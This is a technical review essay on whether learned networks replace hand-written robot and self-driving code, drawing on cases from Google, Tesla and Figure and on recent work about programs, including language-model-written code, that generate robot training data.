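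## Whether scripted parts really get replaced

If the bitter lesson holds in robotics, hand-written code should be disappearing from robots and cars. If bootstrapping is how this happens, the learned parts that replace a scripted system should be trained on that system's own logs. Some well-known companies have deleted a lot of code, but they mostly trained their learned parts on data from other sources.

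| Case | Hand-written part removed | What stayed | What the learned part trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's grasping arms, 2018 | a weak grasping script | the code that scored each grasp | the script's attempts, then the network's own |
| Tesla's city driving, 2024 | over 300,000 lines of C++ | the highway driving code, for several more months | mostly human driving |
| Figure's humanoid, 2026 | 109,504 lines of C++ for balance and coordination | a division into layers that run at different speeds | human movements, copied in simulation |

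Each company is the main source for its own case.

### What Google, Tesla and Figure took out

Google's case follows the prediction most closely. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to pick up objects with seven robot arms. Each arm had one camera over its shoulder and earned a reward of 1 if it was holding an object at the end of an attempt. Random movements hardly ever earn that reward, so the team first ran a randomised script that succeeded 15–30% of the time, then switched to the network once the network's success rate reached 50%. The arms made 580,000 attempts over several weeks, and the final policy succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it hadn't trained on.

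The policy could overtake such a poor script because it didn't copy it. It learned a function Q(s, a), roughly the chance that an attempt ends well if the gripper makes movement a in situation s. In simplified form, training pushes

Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is any movement the gripper could make there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Failed attempts are useful too, because they lower the estimate for the movements that led to them. To choose a movement, the program samples 64 candidates, scores them with Q, samples a second batch around the best six and picks from those. The script's low success rate therefore put no ceiling on the network's.

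However, this script only started the training and was never used commercially. Some hand-written code also remained in the training process, where it judged each grasp by having the arm drop the object and comparing camera images.

Tesla released a product, FSD v12, with release notes stating that one network had replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for city streets (Electrek, *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, 2024). At an earlier demonstration, Elon Musk said that version 12 had "basically none" of those lines, as InsideEVs reported. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, an academic review by Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), describes this as replacing the entire driving system. But highway driving kept its hand-written commands until the end of September 2024 (Hetzner, *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*,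 2025).

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training starts by copying people's driving, then uses reinforcement learning on rare situations, some of them simulated. The network didn't learn to drive from the deleted code, but that code probably helped indirectly. It was good enough to sell, and every time a driver took over, the car recorded a place where the software had failed.

Public evidence on how much better the learned version drove is weak. In January 2025 Musk praised a rise from 85 to 724 highway miles between critical interventions, based on figures that drivers submitted to a tracking website. Hetzner pointed out that the earlier figure included software from before the network took over highway driving, and that the improvement looked much more gradual if counted from that switch. In cities, where the network was already driving, the distance between critical interventions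 rose from 21 miles to 40. At Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't fully stop, apparently a learned habit that a hand-written rule would have forbidden. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of people stop fully.

Figure's old C++ controller seems to have contributed even less to its replacement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* argues that humanoids with separate controllers for walking and handling objects are slow and brittle, because they have to stop walking and steady themselves before they reach. The replacement, System 0, is a network with 10 million parameters that commands the joints 1,000 times a second. It learned to copy over 1,000 hours of human movement in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, and Figure mentions no training data from the C++ controller. A second network still sets the joint targets, and a third interprets the scene and the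 instructions, so engineers still choose where one layer ends and the next begins.

In Figure's video, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 separate actions. The Decoder noted that the dishes were plastic and that Figure didn't publish an error rate or say how many attempts the video took.

Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's main example, trained new models on recordings from its own working robots. But those models were competing with earlier learned models, which were first trained in simulation, so even this case doesn't show a learned part replacing a script that produced its training data.

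### Programs as teachers

A program can also train its successor without ever running on the real machine. Ha, Florence and Song (2023), in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, used a language model to collect data for 18 simulated tasks, such as putting a parcel in a mailbox:

1. The language model splits the task into subtasks and picks the object to handle in each.
2. Ordinary planning code tries a random grasp, a random placement and a collision-free path. It has access to the simulator's exact record of every object.
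3. The language model writes a short test for success, such as checking whether the mailbox's flag is up.
4. If the test fails, the robot tries again with another random grasp, starting from wherever the objects now lie.
5. The successful recordings train a single network, which receives camera images, the gripper's position and the written task.

Averaged over five groups of tasks, the network succeeded 33.2 percentage points more often than the program that produced its data, even though the network had no access to the exact positions.

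Keeping only the successes explains part of the gain. Suppose a program grasps a mug by the rim half the time and by the body the other half, and that rim grasps hold 30% of the time and body grasps 90%. The program succeeds 60% of the time, but 75% of its successes are body grasps. A network that copies the successes in those proportions succeeds 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 90% = 75% of the time. In general, if p is the success rate of each possible choice, the gain from filtering is

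variance of p ÷ average of p,

which is 0.09 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15 here. If every choice works equally well and the failures are bad luck, the variance is zero and filtering gains nothing.

The retries help in a different way, by adding recordings of failed grasps followed by successful ones to the training data. Ha and colleagues found that the network learned to retry in the same way. The network can also correct its movement as new images arrive, whereas the program follows a path planned beforehand. But a network that copies a program doesn't always outperform it. The NetHack agents trained on a scripted bot still fell short of the best bots.

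Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, compared training data generated by programs with data recorded by people, using a real two-armed robot. For each of five tasks, a coding agent received one short recording of the scene, rebuilt the scene in simulation and wrote a controller. The controller had to pass a test that the agent couldn't read, from starting positions that the agent hadn't practised on. A video model then redrew each simulated run to look like real footage without changing the movement. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 of these episodes per task, and trained a second copy on 100 episodes per task that people recorded by steering the robot. They trained a third copy on the programs' movements with ordinary simulator images that had randomised textures and lighting. The table gives successes out of 100 real trials.

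| Source of the training data | Original scene | New tablecloth and coloured light |
|---|---|---|
| People steering the robot | 84 | 46 |
| Program, redrawn by the video model | 93 | 87 |
| Program, ordinary simulator images | 26 | 21 |

The nine-trial lead in the original scene could be mostly luck, so the program's data probably trained the policy about as well as the human recordings did. The last two rows used the same movements, so the drop from 93 to 26 comes from the images. The lead of 87 to 46 under new conditions overstates the advantage of the program's data, because the video model had varied the tabletop and lighting in that data, while the human recordings all showed one scene. Varying the human recordings in the same way would have made the comparison fairer. All three policies also started from π0.5, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, so the programs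 added tasks to an existing policy rather than training one from scratch.

One of the five tasks was folding a towel twice, which is hard to script on a real robot. The program only had to fold simulated cloth, and the policy trained on its data folded the real towel at least as often as the policy trained on human demonstrations. Setting up a task cost $26 on average and each episode cost another $0.80, so 100 episodes came to about $106. An hour of data cost $107, compared with a quote of $117 for human operators in China and an estimated $290 for labour alone in North America. In China, the saving is small unless a team needs many hours of the same task. The method also needs a simulator that can reproduce the task's physics, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one kind of robot.

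A script that always completes a task can still produce poor training data. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, wrote scripts that demonstrated two simulated tasks in four styles. One style kept the path, the gripper's angle and the timing consistent, and each of the others varied one of these. Every demonstration completed its task. For each style, they trained four policies on 30 demonstrations each and gave every policy ten attempts.

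| Demonstrations | Grasping | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Varied path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Varied gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Varied timing | 2.5% | 0% |

With so few examples, varied demonstrations pair similar views with different movements, and the network can't learn which differences matter. Ha and colleagues' program relied on random variety, which probably worked because their simulator could keep producing recordings. In a later test by Sun and colleagues, people demonstrated grasps with their own hands and a real robot ran the trained policies. The policies learned to go round an obstacle on either side after 30 demonstrations of each route.

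Scripts have the advantage of being more consistent than people. Policies taught by the novices in this study succeeded 14% of the time at first, and 75% after the novices practised with augmented-reality cues for path, angle and speed. A script can repeat a movement almost exactly from the start. The coding agent's data in PyRUA-DataFarm benefited from this because the video model varied the surroundings while the movements stayed fixed. Sun and colleagues used only one type of policy, and a large pretrained model might cope better with variety.

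Their result also means that improving teaching programs takes a lot of compute, because counting successful demonstrations isn't enough. A policy has to be trained on them and tested. Li and colleagues' Eurekaverse, which writes training environments and judges them by the policies they produce, gives an idea of how much. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

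### Why replacement stalls

Data from a script cover only what the script attempts, and filtering for success can narrow them further. Suppose 10% of mugs are shiny, and the script picks up a shiny mug 20% of the time and any other mug 90% of the time. Shiny mugs then make up only 2.4% of the successful recordings, so the learned part gets the least practice where the script most needs replacing. With up to five independent attempts at each mug, the script eventually picks up 67% of the shiny ones, and their share rises to about 7%. But retries can't produce a grasp that the script never tries. Google's arms got past this limit by practising with the learned policy, much as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself, but a robot that practises this way while serving customers will drop more mugs.

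Modules can also come to depend on each other's errors. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) warns against stacking one model on another to correct its mistakes. Once several corrections have built up, improving any single part can make the whole system worse, which the paper calls an "improvement deadlock". On the mug arm, suppose the old pose estimator always places the mug 8 mm too far left, and an engineer has set the grasping code to aim 8 mm to the right to compensate. A new estimator without this error does better on its own test, but the gripper now closes 8 mm off centre. If the fingers have only 5 mm to spare, almost every grasp fails.

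An engineer who knows about the correction can delete it in a minute. The correction is much harder to find when it is spread across the weights of a learned grasping network, and the network would need retraining with the new estimator. OpenAI Five had a related problem with Buyback, when the rest of the policy adapted to a learned replacement that was still making bad choices. Replacing a whole block of code at once avoids some of these mismatches, which may be one reason Tesla switched all of its city driving in one update.

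A third reason is that it is hard to show that a new module is better than a working script. If the script succeeds 80% of the time and the module 90%, a team needs about 200 attempts with each for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 99% and 99.5%, it needs about 4,700 attempts with each, or 78 hours of robot time in total at 30 seconds per attempt. The new module may also fail in unfamiliar ways, so keeping the script is often sensible. Understanding AI reported a similar attitude to architecture at Waymo, quoting the company's Dragomir Anguelov as saying, "We will take the thing that works best."

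Learned parts can also lose abilities when a team adds new ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, cite a test in which π0.5 trained on five real-world tasks one after another, and its average score fell from 86.9 to 31.4. Training on all five tasks together usually reduces this forgetting, but then the team has to keep the old data and retrain whenever it adds a task.

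### From networks back to code

Earlier program-writing systems mostly relied on learned networks to find objects, even when ordinary code did the rest. Hu and colleagues replaced those networks by having Claude Opus 5.5 write the perception code as well, along with a shared library for grasping, carrying, pushing and pouring. The finished code runs without a language model, VLA or object recogniser.

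The perception code works roughly like this:

1. It uses the joint angles to calculate where the robot's own arms appear in the image, and ignores those pixels.
2. It marks pixels whose colour differs from the table's, and groups them into possible objects.
3. It finds where an object touches the table. If the camera is at c and the line of sight through a pixel has direction d, the line meets a table of height z₀ at c + λd, with λ = (z₀ − c_z)/d_z, where c_z and d_z are the vertical parts of c and d.
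4. It places the object's known 3D shape near that point, then shifts and turns it until it best fits the image.

The code stores each position in a variable, so it can still locate a cube after covering it with a cup. On RoboDojo's 42 simulated two-armed tasks, the programs succeeded 70.24% of the time, compared with 31.38% for the next best system on the leaderboard at the time, an agent that calls a VLA. Their success rate was highest on tasks that need memory, at 89.9%, and fell to 56.4% on the longest tasks.

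The programs also used very little computing power. Half of their decisions took 0.3 milliseconds or less on an ordinary processor, mostly because they were continuing a movement already planned. Hu and colleagues estimate that an episode needed 0.8–2.4% of the computing a VLA would use. They calculated the programs' computing from measured running time, assuming that the processor always ran at full speed, which overstates it. They estimated the VLAs' computing from the models' reported sizes rather than measuring it. The estimate also leaves out the computing the language model used to write the code, a step that a team has to repeat for each new task. On new tasks, development took up to 15 hours to reach an average success rate of 47%.

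The comparison that produced the 39-point lead over the other systems was not entirely fair. RoboDojo publishes the camera settings, the robot's exact shape and the dimensions of the objects, and the programs contain these as constants. On a real robot, someone would have to measure them. When the benchmark randomised the objects, the room and the clutter, success on the generalisation tasks fell from 77.3% to 54.1%. Even with the published information, measurement errors reduced success. In one test, a program succeeded 63% of the time with its own measurements and 83% with the simulator's exact ones. Perception errors and poorly understood contact, such as a shirt slipping out of the gripper, caused 62% of the failures.

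Adding a task did little harm to the old ones. New options in the shared library are off by default, so earlier programs keep running the same code, and the agents accept a change only if it raises the success rate by more than chance variation would. Older tasks whose own code hadn't changed succeeded 79.9% of the time after the new tasks were added, compared with 78.4% before.

Hu and colleagues also suggest using the finished programs to produce training data for VLAs, which would reverse the replacement again, but they haven't trained a VLA this way. The results from PyRUA-DataFarm suggest that the programs' movements could be good enough for a real robot, but that the simulated images would need redrawing first.
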